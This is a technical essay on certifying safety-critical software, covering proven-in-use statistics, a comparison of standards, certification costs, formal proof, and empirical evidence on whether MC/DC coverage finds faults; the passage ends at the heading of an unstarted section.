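Developers often want to use an operating system or controller that was not built to IEC 61508. Annex D of Part 7 gives guidance on justifying such software by its record of operation without failure. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of no failures in t hours is e^(−λt). For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability must be no more than 0.05, which requires about 3/λ hours of failure-free operation. For 99 per cent confidence, about 4.6/λ hours are needed.

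| SIL | Demands without failure, 95% confidence | Hours without failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 1 | 300 | 3 million |

Annex D calculates these figures from the stricter end of each SIL band. Ladkin and Littlewood used the other end and needed only a tenth as much operating experience. They describe a developer who claims SIL 3 for an operating system after about 100 million hours without failure, which is more than their figure of 30 million but less than Annex D's 300 million. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, an engineer's blog post, offers a possible reason for the stricter figure. The component is only one part of a safety function, so it should use only a tenth of the permitted failure rate.

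Ladkin and Littlewood object to the developer's claim mainly because the calculation applies only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs activates. If that combination never occurred in the old installation but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail there despite its record. The calculation also requires that the operators detected every failure. In another of their examples, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon malfunctioned when the assessors switched on a jammer.

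Daniels and Tudor doubt that the statistical model suits most software. A program that mishandles 29 February could run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. Running a thousand copies side by side would multiply the recorded hours without revealing the fault any sooner. Ladkin and Littlewood, by contrast, think that statistical evaluation of safety software should be routine, provided someone can show that its conditions hold. Both pairs reject claims based only on a count of hours. Ladkin (2013) reported in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* that the German national committee considered the 2010 criteria inappropriate.

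### How the sector standards compare

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars, with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 for railway software in 2023. IEC 62304 covers medical device software and has three safety classes, A to C. A is the strictest level for aircraft but the least strict for cars and medical devices.

| Standard | Grades, from least to most strict | Structural coverage | What a departure takes | Who judges completion |
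|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft) | D to A | Required: statements from C, decisions from B, MC/DC at A | The authority's agreement to another method | The certification authority or its delegates |
| IEC 61508 (industry) | SIL 1 to 4 | Highly recommended: statements from SIL 2, branches from SIL 3, MC/DC at SIL 4 | A written reason, agreed with the assessor | An assessor, whose independence increases with the SIL |
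| ISO 26262 (cars) | ASIL A to D | Highly recommended: statements at A and B, branches from B, MC/DC at D | A written reason why other methods meet the requirement | The manufacturer, with independent assessment at the higher ASILs |
| EN 50716 (rail) | Basic integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 | Under EN 50128, branches recommended at SIL 1 and 2, highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 | A written reason for using other techniques | An independent assessor |
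| IEC 62304 (medical devices) | Class A to C | None prescribed | Not applicable | The manufacturer, then whoever reviews the device for the market |

Qt, which sells a coverage tool, lists how strongly the car and railway standards recommend branch coverage. Published summaries often make such recommendations sound compulsory. For instance, *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) says ISO 26262 requires MC/DC at ASIL D, although the standard highly recommends it and accepts a reasoned alternative.

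IEC 62304 leaves the most to the manufacturer's discretion. For classes B and C, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria for each software unit and verifies that the unit meets them. Before release, it must also list the known remaining faults and, for these two classes, show that those faults do not create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer can therefore finish class C software, whose failure could kill a patient, without measuring structural coverage.

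### Prescribing techniques or prescribing objectives

Technique lists are useful in practice because a company building its first safety controller can see what assessors will expect, and assessors can check whether it has done the work. The lists also record the opinion of many specialists. According to the 1997 draft, HR techniques are, other things being equal, more effective than R techniques at preventing faults or limiting their effects.

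The most serious criticism is that nobody has shown how the lists relate to the failure rates that define the SILs. Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, acknowledged that some companies could demonstrate high software quality over decades, but attributed this partly to their culture and stable staff. He knew of no reliable figures for quality at SIL 1 or above that depended only on the methods used. He was advocating mathematical methods, but his objection does not depend on them.

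Vague entries make the problem worse. "Formal methods" covers hundreds of techniques, while "reliability block diagrams" refers to one calculation. In *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, Ladkin (2011) imagined a summer intern proving mathematically that a design meets its requirements. The developer could then tick "formal methods", even if the intern had misunderstood the requirements or checked a design that differed from the product.

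Ladkin wanted developers to show instead that the requirements are consistent, that the design fulfils them, that the source code fulfils the design, and that the compiled code fulfils the source. They would also show that run-time errors, such as division by zero, cannot contribute to a dangerous failure. He proposed redefining the software SILs so that statistical tests could confirm SILs 1 to 3. His SIL 3 would mean about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, and confirming that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 300,000 hours of testing without failure. That is about 34 years on one machine, or four months on a hundred if the tests can run in parallel.

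SILs also cause confusion across standards. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, Redmill complained that standards derive SILs differently and that none explains them satisfactorily. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) matches the grades of several standards by hourly failure rate and includes the levels of DO-178C, even though those levels set no such rate for software.

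DO-178C's objectives let developers adopt better methods if they can demonstrate the result. This works best where an authority has the expertise to judge unfamiliar evidence. In practice, the objectives differ less sharply from IEC 61508's lists of techniques, because many of them also concern how people do the work, and MC/DC is a specific technique. Both rest on expert agreement rather than data, but the lack of data is a bigger problem for IEC 61508 because a SIL is a claim about probability. Completing the SIL 3 list may well produce better software, but it does not show that the software fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand.

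### The third edition

The 2010 edition is still in force. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, announced the first full draft of its successor in October 2022 and predicted that parts of it would make some people very unhappy. IEC sent national committees the draft for vote of the software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), on 21 February 2025, and voting closed on 16 May. IEC registered the final draft on 1 June 2026 and voting on it closed on 13 November, but as of early December IEC had not published the new edition. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

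The new software part adds requirements on regression testing, which the 2010 edition covered mainly through entries in its technique tables. It also gathers the traceability requirements for the whole lifecycle into one table. Analysis of how the software could fail moves from the final assessment to architectural design, when the design is still easy to change. A new annex covers tools such as compilers and test tools. In the 2025 draft, this annex was binding and required developers to plan their use of each tool and classify the tool by that use, much as DO-178C bases tool qualification on the certification credit a team claims from a tool. The same draft made Annex A binding but Annex B only informative, so any coverage grades in Annex B would be guidance.

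For existing software, the new edition incorporates a 2016 specification and extends it to SC 3 and SC 4. IEC has also revised the proven-in-use annex, adding explanations and examples. Part 1 introduces independence requirements for people who carry out safety assurance activities. According to IEC, it also clarifies how the standard's scope applies to artificial intelligence.

The new edition partly addresses Ladkin's complaint about vague entries. It clarifies its requirements on formal methods and refers to a separate specification from IEC (2024), with a table of the properties that each mathematical technique assures. Using that table, a developer can state what a proof established about the shutdown software, such as that its design fulfils its requirements, and not only that the team used a formal method.

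## What the work costs and what reduces it

Companies rarely publish what they spend on certifying software, and many of the available figures come from firms that sell tools or advice. The most useful figures come from engineers writing about their own employers' projects, but these are also mostly estimates.

### How much of the budget goes on verification

Verification covers all the reviews, analyses and tests. *Formalise to automate*, a 2018 Airbus paper by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, puts it at more than half the cost of developing avionics software, and at about 70 per cent under the company's older process. They did not publish the accounts behind this figure, and they were arguing for a new process that would lower it.

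Moy and Ledinot (2013), writing with Airbus engineers in *Testing or Formal Verification*, give a much higher figure. They write that projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development activities, which would be about 88 per cent of the total. That figure is a maximum, taken from a NASA call for research proposals, so 70 per cent is the better guide.

Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reported that Rockwell Collins had for the first time spent more on certification than on product development. The certification cost reflects the difficulty of getting approval in several countries as well as the work on software.

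### Cost per line, and what a higher level adds

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on the program-proving tool of that name, puts the cost of certifying a complex level A system at $25 million or more. It also reports that level A developers produce 3 to 12 lines of code a day, which it converts to about $100 a line. That figure fits only the fastest rate. If an engineer's day costs $1,200, 12 lines a day comes to $100 a line, but 3 lines a day comes to $400. Aviation Today's *DO-178C* also gives $100 a line "in some cases" and attributes the figure to Real-Time Innovations, a software vendor.

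The lines-per-day figures appear to come from a Rockwell Collins report on certifying future aircraft radios, written when DO-178B was in force. It gives 8 to 20 lines a day at level B, 15 to 40 at level C and 25 to 64 at level D. At the middle of each range, a line of code takes nearly twice as long at level A as at level B, and almost four times as long as at level C.

Hilderman, whose firm sells training and advice on DO-178C, gives much lower figures. *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* puts the cost of level D at 15 per cent above that of ordinary software of medium quality and level C at 35 per cent above level D, and calls the difference between levels A and B "quite minor". The percentages are not quite consistent, because together they make level C about 55 per cent more expensive than ordinary software, while the same page gives 25 to 40 per cent as the initial cost of DO-178C in general.

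Level A adds few objectives to those of level B, which supports Hilderman's lower estimate, but it also requires independence for more checks, which supports Rockwell Collins's higher one. Neither source compared the same program at two levels, and level A code may also be harder to write. The extra cost of level A over level B could therefore be anything from slight to a near doubling.

### What engineers would pay for anyway

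The largest public survey is old and records opinions. Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues conducted it for NASA and the FAA and reported it in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (1999). In it, 300 people in the US industry said what each activity cost and how much of it a company would keep if DO-178B did not require it.

| Activity | Called the cost substantial or worse | Would do as much, or almost as much, without the requirement |
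|---|---|---|
| MC/DC (level A experience only) | 75% | 24% |
| Traceability | 55% | 66% |
| Independence | 48% | 59% |
| Tool qualification | 40% | under 37% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |

Most respondents found traceability expensive but would have kept it, which suggests that it is worth the expense. Respondents resented MC/DC most, although nearly half of those with level A experience called it somewhat or extremely valuable. The respondents were not a random sample, and they answered long before mainstream free compilers could measure MC/DC. On the HETE-2 satellite, MC/DC took about 40 per cent of testing time.

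Some of the money was wasted. More than half of the respondents had made document revisions near the end of a project that did not affect safety or maintenance, and most of those said the revisions delayed approval. Of 52 people who had dealt with more than one FAA certification office, 39 had received inconsistent guidance, which often added major costs. Twenty years later, *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) still reported complaints about subjective audits.

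### What drives the cost

Testing individual routines is one of the largest costs. In the older Airbus process that Brahmi and colleagues describe, a tester worked out inputs and expected outputs by hand for every function, the test ran on the target hardware, and a colleague reviewed it. The low-level requirements were typically written as informal pseudo-code, the practice EASA had criticised, so much of this effort went into checking one version of an algorithm against another.

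Sun, Brain and colleagues report in *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* that low-level tests take two days per function, including debugging and review. The figure is based on the experience of their team, which came from Oxford University and three companies, including the engine maker Rolls-Royce. At that rate, a program of 250,000 lines, with 25 lines per function, would need 20,000 days of work. They give this as 50 person-years, but it is about 91 at 220 working days a year.

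Changes to requirements take more work the later they come. A change made before anyone has written code needs little more than another review. Once testing has begun, the same change can reopen the design, code, tests, trace links and coverage results, and independent reviewers must look at all of them again.

### A budget for a small level A component

Suppose the spoiler software has 2,000 lines in 80 functions, with 40 high-level and 160 low-level requirements. The team already has a test bench and a qualified coverage tool, and an engineer's day costs $1,200. A quarter of the requirements change after testing begins, and each time one changes, the team has to redo half the work on it. The rate for low-level tests comes from Sun and colleagues; the others are assumptions.

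| Work | Basis | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and liaison with the authority | Fixed | 40 |
| High-level requirements | 1 day each | 40 |
| Low-level requirements and design | A quarter of a day per requirement | 40 |
| Code | 50 lines a day | 40 |
| Independent reviews of requirements, design and code | Half the time taken to write them | 60 |
| Low-level tests | 2 days per function | 160 |
| Tests of high-level requirements on the target computer | 2 days per requirement | 80 |
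| Coverage analysis and explaining gaps | Three-quarters of a day per function | 60 |
| Trace data, configuration control and quality assurance | Fixed | 40 |
| Late changes | One-eighth of the work from high-level requirements to coverage | 60 |
| **Total** | | **620** |

The component costs $744,000, or $372 a line, and the team produces 3.2 lines a day, near the slow end of the Rockwell Collins range. Reviews, tests and coverage analysis, together with their share of the late changes, take 65 per cent of the days, while writing the code takes 6 per cent.

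Even a one-number change to the component after approval requires an impact analysis, repeated tests and a new acceptance, so every release involves a fixed amount of work. If the original approval predates DO-178C, the team must also follow EASA or FAA guidance on moving to the newer standard. Suppose the fixed work takes 20 days and each small fix adds two. Five fixes would take 110 days if released separately and 30 if released together, so the developer has a strong reason to hold the first fix until all five are ready. Hayhurst and colleagues warned in their survey report that excessive cost and delay can harm safety by holding back improvements.

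### Simpler decisions and generated code

Simplifying decisions saves less effort than the complaints about MC/DC suggest, because most decisions in Chilenski's sample already had only one condition. Redesign is worthwhile for the few with six or more conditions, provided programmers do not just spread the same logic across several statements. Even if simpler logic halved the 60 days of coverage analysis, the budget would fall by only about 5 per cent. Automatic coverage tools also shorten this analysis, but somebody still has to explain the gaps. One respondent to the 1999 survey said that knowing about MC/DC from the start had improved the design, while thinking about coverage only at verification time brought little benefit.

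In model-based development with a qualified code generator, nobody has to write the code or review it against the model. This removes 40 days of coding and 20 of review from the budget, or about 11 per cent of the total once late changes are included. Later changes also take less work, because engineers edit the model and generate the code again. They still have to test the compiled program, and a mistake in the model passes straight into the code. Qualifying the generator at TQL-1 would cost more than a component this small could ever save, so the saving depends on many projects sharing one generator.

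Generated code also has a regular structure, which makes it easier to analyse. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, Souyris, Wiels and colleagues describe Astrée, a tool that checks for run-time errors. It analysed 500,000 lines of Airbus control programs generated from models, with almost no false alarms.

### Proof in place of tests

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a team replace some tests with mathematical proof. An engineer writes a low-level requirement as a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition states what must be true of the function's inputs, and the postcondition states what must be true when the function finishes. For `spoiler_command`, the postcondition would be that the command is "extend" exactly when A and ((L and R) or W) is true. A tool works backwards through the code to calculate what must be true at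 the start for the postcondition to hold, and a theorem prover tries to show that the precondition guarantees this starting condition.

A successful proof covers every input the precondition allows. If a programmer had left `or speed = 99.9` in the expression, an error the earlier tests missed, the proof would fail because the code would violate the contract at that speed.

Structural coverage has no meaning when no test runs, so DO-333 puts four other checks in its place. Moy and Ledinot explain them:

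- The team has verified every requirement and justified every assumption behind the proofs, for instance that `check_inputs` never passes on a speed above 250 knots.
- The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- No output depends on an input that the design does not connect to it.
- No code lacks a requirement. People must check this by review or other non-formal analysis, because any practical proof tool would miss some of that code.

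A proof about source code also doesn't cover errors the compiler introduces. The team must show that the proved properties still hold in the compiled program, or use a compiler that has itself been proved correct. One such compiler, CompCert, took massive effort to build, but *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes that using it requires no extra effort from programmers.

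### What Airbus and Dassault Aviation found

Since 2002, Airbus has used "unit proof" in place of some low-level tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. It started under DO-178B, with the authorities' agreement. Airbus kept the tests of the integrated software because the high-level requirements were informal and because timing and hardware have to be tested by running the software. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier, but they don't say how much less.

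From 2004, Dassault engineers experimented with proof on the flight control software of Falcon business jets, to show that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred assertions about the code. Analysis by hand took about a person-month for every release. Setting up the proof took about the same, but the team could then largely repeat it automatically. The first release therefore saved no effort, and each later one saved roughly a person-month until a substantial change in the algorithms required new expert work. Dassault had never used tests for this purpose, so proof replaced manual analysis rather than testing.

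Later accounts have made these results sound larger. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports typical savings of 30 to 50 per cent and cites the article by Moy and Ledinot as one of two sources, but the article contains no such figure. The same survey acknowledges that Airbus has released no financial estimates.

In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues acknowledged that the effect of proof on efficiency at Airbus had been limited so far. Engineers still wrote designs informally and then spent considerable effort preparing them for the proof tools. Under the new process, they write the design in a formal language, and software uses it to generate either a proof task or most of a test. Engineers can choose whichever method suits each function.

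Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. It had not reached that target and had no firm measurements, but it expected a 50 per cent cut on its first two projects. On one small driver, tools generated 78 per cent of the design, code and verification data, but that figure does not measure the working time saved. In the spoiler budget, halving the time for low-level design, low-level tests and coverage analysis would save about 146 days, or 24 per cent of the total.

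Few other companies were considering DO-333 in 2017, and Sun and colleagues attributed this to the perceived cost of formal methods and the difficulty of qualifying the tools. Their alternative keeps the tests but generates them from formal contracts, so engineers can review the tests like any others. It adds boundary values to MC/DC, which raises the number of test conditions for "M is at least 0 and N is at most 1,000" from three to eight. On two Rolls-Royce components, the generated tests ran every statement in ten of eleven routines and 69 per cent of the statements in the eleventh. Engineers first had to write contracts for the existing code, and the team did not report MC/DC results or measure how much time the method saved.

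## Whether coverage criteria find faults

In the 1999 survey, MC/DC was the activity engineers most often called expensive and least often said they would keep. Whether it is worth the money depends on how many faults it reveals that requirements-based tests alone would miss.

A team can use coverage as a check or as a target, and the evidence for the two uses is very different, even though both can end with the same percentage. In DO-178C, coverage is a check. The team measures it on tests already written from the requirements and looks for the cause of each gap. When coverage is a target, a person or a tool looks for inputs that will exercise each piece of code and stops when coverage reaches 100 per cent.

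### What a coverage check found on a satellite

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, tested the software that controls the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite built at MIT for NASA. The program has about 6,000 lines of C, and its failure could lose the satellite. Like avionics software, it has a lot of switching logic, which moves it between ten modes depending on sensor readings and time delays.

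Dupuy and Leveson began with functional tests, using a simulator that supplied the sun's direction, the magnetic field and the satellite's motion. These tests found many errors, including a threshold that was a thousand times too large, missing conditions, and a mode that the software could leave before the required delay had passed. They measured coverage and added tests for the gaps only after this stage, so the study shows what the coverage work added to functional testing.

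Most of the gaps were in error handling. No functional test had simulated a sensor fault, an impossible voltage or a clock that jumped backwards. Several of the checks for these conditions were not in the specification, so a tester working from it had no reason to try them. The analysis also revealed code that could never run, which the team removed.

One gap in coverage revealed a serious mistake. The satellite's inertia matrix, which describes how its mass resists rotation, changes when its solar paddles unfold. An early version of the program recorded the paddles' state as 0 or 1. Programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so that "all deployed" became 15, but some of the code still compared the value with 1. With the paddles deployed, that code chose the matrix for stowed paddles. The two matrices are so similar that the simulated satellite behaved almost normally, and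 the functional tests passed. The error was found because the comparison was never true.

Most of the added tests showed that the software was correct, but a few exposed further errors. When a test supplied an invalid magnetometer selection, the error-handling code used an uninitialized pointer and crashed the program. Another test showed that an error in one sun sensor made the software discard the data from all of them. This response was sensible for a brief interruption but not for a permanent sensor failure.

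This is good evidence for using coverage as a check, but much weaker evidence for MC/DC in particular. Decision coverage would also have revealed the paddle error. Dupuy and Leveson acknowledged this but attributed it to the form of the expression, and thought that decision coverage would generally miss such errors. They concluded that a weaker criterion would not have been enough, but only one problem was found solely because of MC/DC, and it would have caused no damage.

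MC/DC also added little testing time over decision coverage. The 40 per cent of testing time was for all the coverage analysis and added tests, not just the extra work that MC/DC required. Only 11 per cent of the decisions had more than one condition, so the two criteria mostly required the same tests. The programmers had kept decisions simple by nesting "if" statements, a style that Dupuy and Leveson considered error-prone. The functional tests had already found a mistake in one set of these nested statements.

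The study covers one program, and its tests ran on a workstation rather than on the satellite's processor. It did not compare measuring coverage with spending the same amount of time on additional functional tests. A tester who tried to simulate every sensor fault might have found the crash without measuring coverage.

### Which mistakes in logic MC/DC can detect

Chilenski called structural coverage a "check and balance" on requirements-based verification. He thought it was valuable mainly for exposing weaknesses in how a team works, rather than for finding errors. The most common weakness he had noticed behind coverage gaps was an undocumented design decision, which should usually have become a derived requirement.

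He nevertheless calculated how likely each criterion is to detect wrong logic. A decision with four conditions has 16 combinations of values, and each can produce true or false, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible functions, of which one is correct. He assumed that a faulty program is equally likely to contain any of the others. Each test eliminates about half of the wrong functions that remain. One test, the minimum for statement coverage, gives a 50 per cent chance of detecting the error. Two tests, the minimum for decision coverage, give 75 per cent. The five tests for unique-cause MC/DC leave 2,047 wrong functions undetected, so the chance of detection is 97 per cent. Masking MC/DC needs at least four tests, which give 94 per cent.

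In this model only the number of tests matters, so any five different tests would do as well as five chosen for MC/DC. Chilenski pointed this out himself and left open whether choosing tests by MC/DC's rules is any better than choosing them at random.

Real mistakes also differ from random functions. A programmer who types "L or R" for "L and R" in the spoiler rule gets a function that is wrong for only two of the sixteen combinations, when the spoilers are armed, the wheels are slow and exactly one gear is loaded. Five different combinations picked at random would include at least one of these 54 per cent of the time. Every set of tests that achieves MC/DC includes both, and so catches the mistake, because tests cannot show the effect of each gear without them.

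Chilenski also injected typical mistakes, such as wrong operators, into every expression that has up to four conditions and repeats none of them, and into most such expressions with five. He then tried every minimum-size test set that achieves MC/DC.

| Conditions | Injected errors detected, unique-cause MC/DC | Injected errors detected, masking MC/DC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
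| 4 | 94.8% | 94.5% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 91.2% |

A third form, which allows masking only for conditions that cannot change independently, gave the same results as unique-cause MC/DC. These figures support DO-178C's acceptance of masking, but they also show that MC/DC misses 5 to 9 per cent of the errors it is designed to detect. They do not cover wrong limits, missing requirements or timing errors, and Chilenski had no real faults to test against.

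Averages can also hide differences between test sets that satisfy the same criterion. Kapoor and Bowen (2003) therefore compared all the test sets that satisfy decision coverage, MC/DC and a related criterion for a given logical specification, whereas earlier researchers had sampled them at random. For the spoiler rule, 55 pairs of tests achieve decision coverage, but only ten of them would detect "L or R". Whether a team that satisfies decision coverage catches the mistake therefore depends on which pair its testers choose.

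Other studies of MC/DC have been mostly favourable. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, summarises two of them. Yu and Lau found MC/DC cost-effective compared with other criteria, while Kandl and Kirner found that it missed some faults in an automotive example. But neither these two studies nor Dupuy and Leveson's compared MC/DC with random tests. MC/DC requires more tests than weaker criteria, so its advantage might come simply from the number of tests.

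### The same logic, a different score

Rewriting a program without changing what it does can make MC/DC easier to achieve, as the split version of the spoiler rule showed. Four tests fully cover the split version, but on the single-line version the same tests show the effect of only two of the four conditions, arming and the right gear.

Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, measured how large this effect is in realistic software. They made two versions of each of six civil aviation systems, three from a cockpit display manager and three from flight guidance. In the simple version, no decision had more than one logical operator, and extra variables held the intermediate results. In the complex version, they replaced those variables with the expressions that defined them, which produced longer expressions. They generated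 tests that achieved as much MC/DC as possible on the simple version, then ran those tests on the complex one.

Coverage fell by 29.5 per cent on average, and by between 12 and 86 per cent on individual systems. One set of tests fell from 100 per cent coverage to 13.6 per cent. Coverage hardly changed on two toy examples, so small demonstrations can make the criterion look more robust than it is.

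A lower coverage score matters only if the tests also find fewer faults. Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* by seeding four avionics systems with hundreds or thousands of small faults. In the complex versions of the systems, tests generated for the simple versions found 18 to 99 per cent fewer faults than tests generated for the complex ones. Achieving MC/DC on the complex versions also took 2.3 to 16.7 times as many tests.

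Developers therefore have a financial reason to write simple decisions, even though the resulting coverage is less informative. Many also do so because named intermediate results make a program easier to read. Gay and colleagues recommend letting developers write the program as they like, but measuring MC/DC on a version where each intermediate variable is replaced by its expression. Whalen, Heimdahl and colleagues had already recommended this in *On MC/DC and Implementation Structure* (2008). The advice applies to models too, because common modelling tools measure MC/DC separately for each "and" or "or" block, which is the weakest way to measure it.

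A generator aiming for coverage produced all these tests, so the size of the losses is mainly evidence about coverage as a target. Testers who work from HLR-1 do not know how the programmer divided up the logic, so their tests may lose less when someone rearranges it. The change in score is also a problem for coverage as a check, because a reviewer who sees 100 per cent MC/DC cannot tell how demanding that was without looking at the code.

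### Generated tests against random tests

If coverage is a good target, tests generated to reach it should at least find more faults than the same number of random tests. Gay, Staats and colleagues tested this on seven systems: four from Rockwell Collins for flight guidance and cockpit displays, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. Their study extended a 2012 study of the first five.

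The researchers created 250 faulty versions of each system, each with one small change, such as a wrong operator or variable. They generated tests with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours. They gave it the claim that no input could exercise a particular condition in the required way. If the claim is false, the model checker produces a counterexample, which serves as a test. They then removed redundant tests, and repeated this to obtain 50 test sets for each criterion. For each set, they also drew a random set of tests of equal size.

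They also used coverage more as a check. From 1,000 random tests, they selected sets that kept all the coverage the 1,000 achieved, and compared these with other random sets of the same size. The table gives the median share of faults found for MC/DC when the tester compares only the system's outputs with the expected results.

| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same size | Random, selected for MC/DC | Random, same size |
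|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 76.6% |
| Cockpit display 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 34.7% | 34.3% |
| Cockpit display 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, dosing | 31.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% |

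On all four avionics systems, the tests generated for MC/DC found fewer faults than random tests did. On the other three systems they found far more, but still fewer than half of the faults. The difference comes from how the systems are structured. Random tests reach nearly all of the avionics code, but much of the docking software runs only after a particular sequence of inputs, which random tests almost never produce.

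The generated tests did poorly on the avionics because the model checker produced minimal tests, which were typically one or two steps long and left most inputs at zero or false. The random tests ran for up to ten steps and varied every input, so the effects of a fault had more chance to reach an output. On the first cockpit display, the generated tests ran faulty code whose effects did not reach an output. They found 18.6 per cent of the faults when the testers compared only outputs, and 88.6 per cent when the testers compared every internal variable as well.

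On the four avionics systems, random tests selected for their coverage found slightly more faults than tests chosen at random, though on one system the difference could have been due to chance. On the three non-avionics systems, selecting for coverage made almost no difference, probably because the random tests never came close to full coverage. These results give modest support for using coverage as a check. The comparison is also an imperfect model of certification, where teams add tests to fill coverage gaps and investigate why the gaps exist.

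The infusion pump also had real faults, seven in the dosing software and three in the alarms. Each program's faults were all in a single version, so Gay and colleagues counted failing tests rather than faults found. On the dosing software, 1.8 per cent of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3 per cent of the random tests. Many of the faults were omissions, and coverage cannot reveal missing code. For instance, nobody had specified what the pump should do if requests to start and to cancel an infusion arrived together.

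These results do not show that random testing should replace requirements-based testing. The experiment included no tests written by people, and although random inputs are easy to generate, in certification somebody has to work out the expected result of each test from the requirements. The results do show that how a tester or tool reaches a coverage figure can matter more than the figure. Gay makes a similar point about branch coverage in *To Call, or Not to Call*, observing that people and automatic tools produce very different tests even when both are trying to cover the same branches.

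The results are also a reason for caution about small test sets. Some of the same researchers had found in 2004 that removing tests from a large set while keeping its MC/DC significantly reduced the number of faults it found. Newer tools, such as the prototype Lee and Nam describe, generate the smallest set directly. An engineer selects a decision in a C source file and the prototype generates tests from it, which makes coverage the target. Lee and Nam mention the risk of fitting tests too closely to a coverage measure, but their tool evaluates a set by its coverage and by whether every test in it can run.

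### Requiring the effect to reach an output

The spoiler rule shows how a test can run faulty code without revealing the fault. Suppose the programmer splits the rule into `on_ground` and `command` but forgets the left gear, so that `on_ground` is true whenever the right gear is loaded or the wheels are fast. In one of the four tests that achieve MC/DC on the split version, only the right gear is loaded and the spoilers are disarmed. The program wrongly sets `on_ground` to true, but it still commands "retract" because the spoilers are disarmed, so this test passes, as do the other three.

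Whalen, Gay and colleagues (2013) proposed a criterion to deal with this in *Observable modified condition/decision coverage*. They had found that tests with full MC/DC often ran faulty code without affecting the variables the tester was monitoring. To satisfy Observable MC/DC for the left gear, a test would have to leave only the right gear loaded while the spoilers are armed, so that the left gear's effect reaches the final command. The faulty program would then raise the spoilers, and the test would fail.

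Gay, Staats and colleagues included this criterion in their experiment, again comparing outputs only:

| System | Generated for Observable MC/DC | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 95.3% | 90.1% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 97.5% | 77.4% |
| Cockpit display 1 | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| Cockpit display 2 | 95.7% | 88.9% |
| Shuttle docking | 26.9% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, dosing | 43.3% | 12.1% |
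| Infusion pump, alarms | 58.3% | 15.4% |

The generated tests now found more faults than random tests on every system. On the first cockpit display, they found almost five times as many as the tests generated for ordinary MC/DC. Because the measure follows an effect through the intermediate variables, it also removes much of the incentive to split decisions.

Observable MC/DC is harder to satisfy, however. The generated tests achieved at least 90 per cent coverage on the avionics systems, but only 51 per cent on the docking software and 56 per cent on the pump's dosing software. Some of the missing coverage may be impossible to achieve, and a team would have to justify each such gap. The results for real faults were also mixed. On the dosing software, 40 per cent of the tests generated for Observable MC/DC failed, compared with 30 per cent of the random tests. On the alarm software, the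 figures were 40 and 94 per cent. One of the alarm faults appears only if an alarm condition exists when the pump starts. Random inputs usually created such a condition, while the generated tests tended to start from normal values.

### Coverage and the number of tests

Large test sets usually cover more code than small ones and find more faults, so a link between coverage and fault-finding could be a side effect of size. Namin and Andrews (2009) found that higher coverage is associated with finding more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) compared sets with equal numbers of tests and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault-finding, and that stricter forms of coverage did not necessarily lead to finding more faults. Gopinath and colleagues compared criteria and found that statement coverage, the weakest in DO-178C, led to the best fault-finding. Gay, Staats and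 colleagues reviewed all three studies and concluded that researchers have not reached a consensus.

These studies are a good reason not to rank test sets by coverage percentage, for example by assuming that a set with 95 per cent coverage is better than one with 90. They provide less evidence about coverage as a check, which works by showing a team where to add tests. If researchers hold the number of tests constant, they remove part of the benefit they are trying to measure. The correlation also cannot reflect what happened on HETE-2, where people found the paddle error by asking why a comparison had never been true.

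Comparing finished level A and level B software would give more direct evidence, because only level A requires MC/DC. German, who reviewed the code of the C-130J military transport for the UK, reportedly found little difference between the two levels. This is consistent with MC/DC adding little to decision coverage, but the comparison is not controlled, since developers assign level A to the most critical functions, which may also be the hardest to write. Decisions with several conditions are also rare, so even if MC/DC caught every mistake in them, the difference in the number of faults might be too small to notice.

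## What accidents and service experience show

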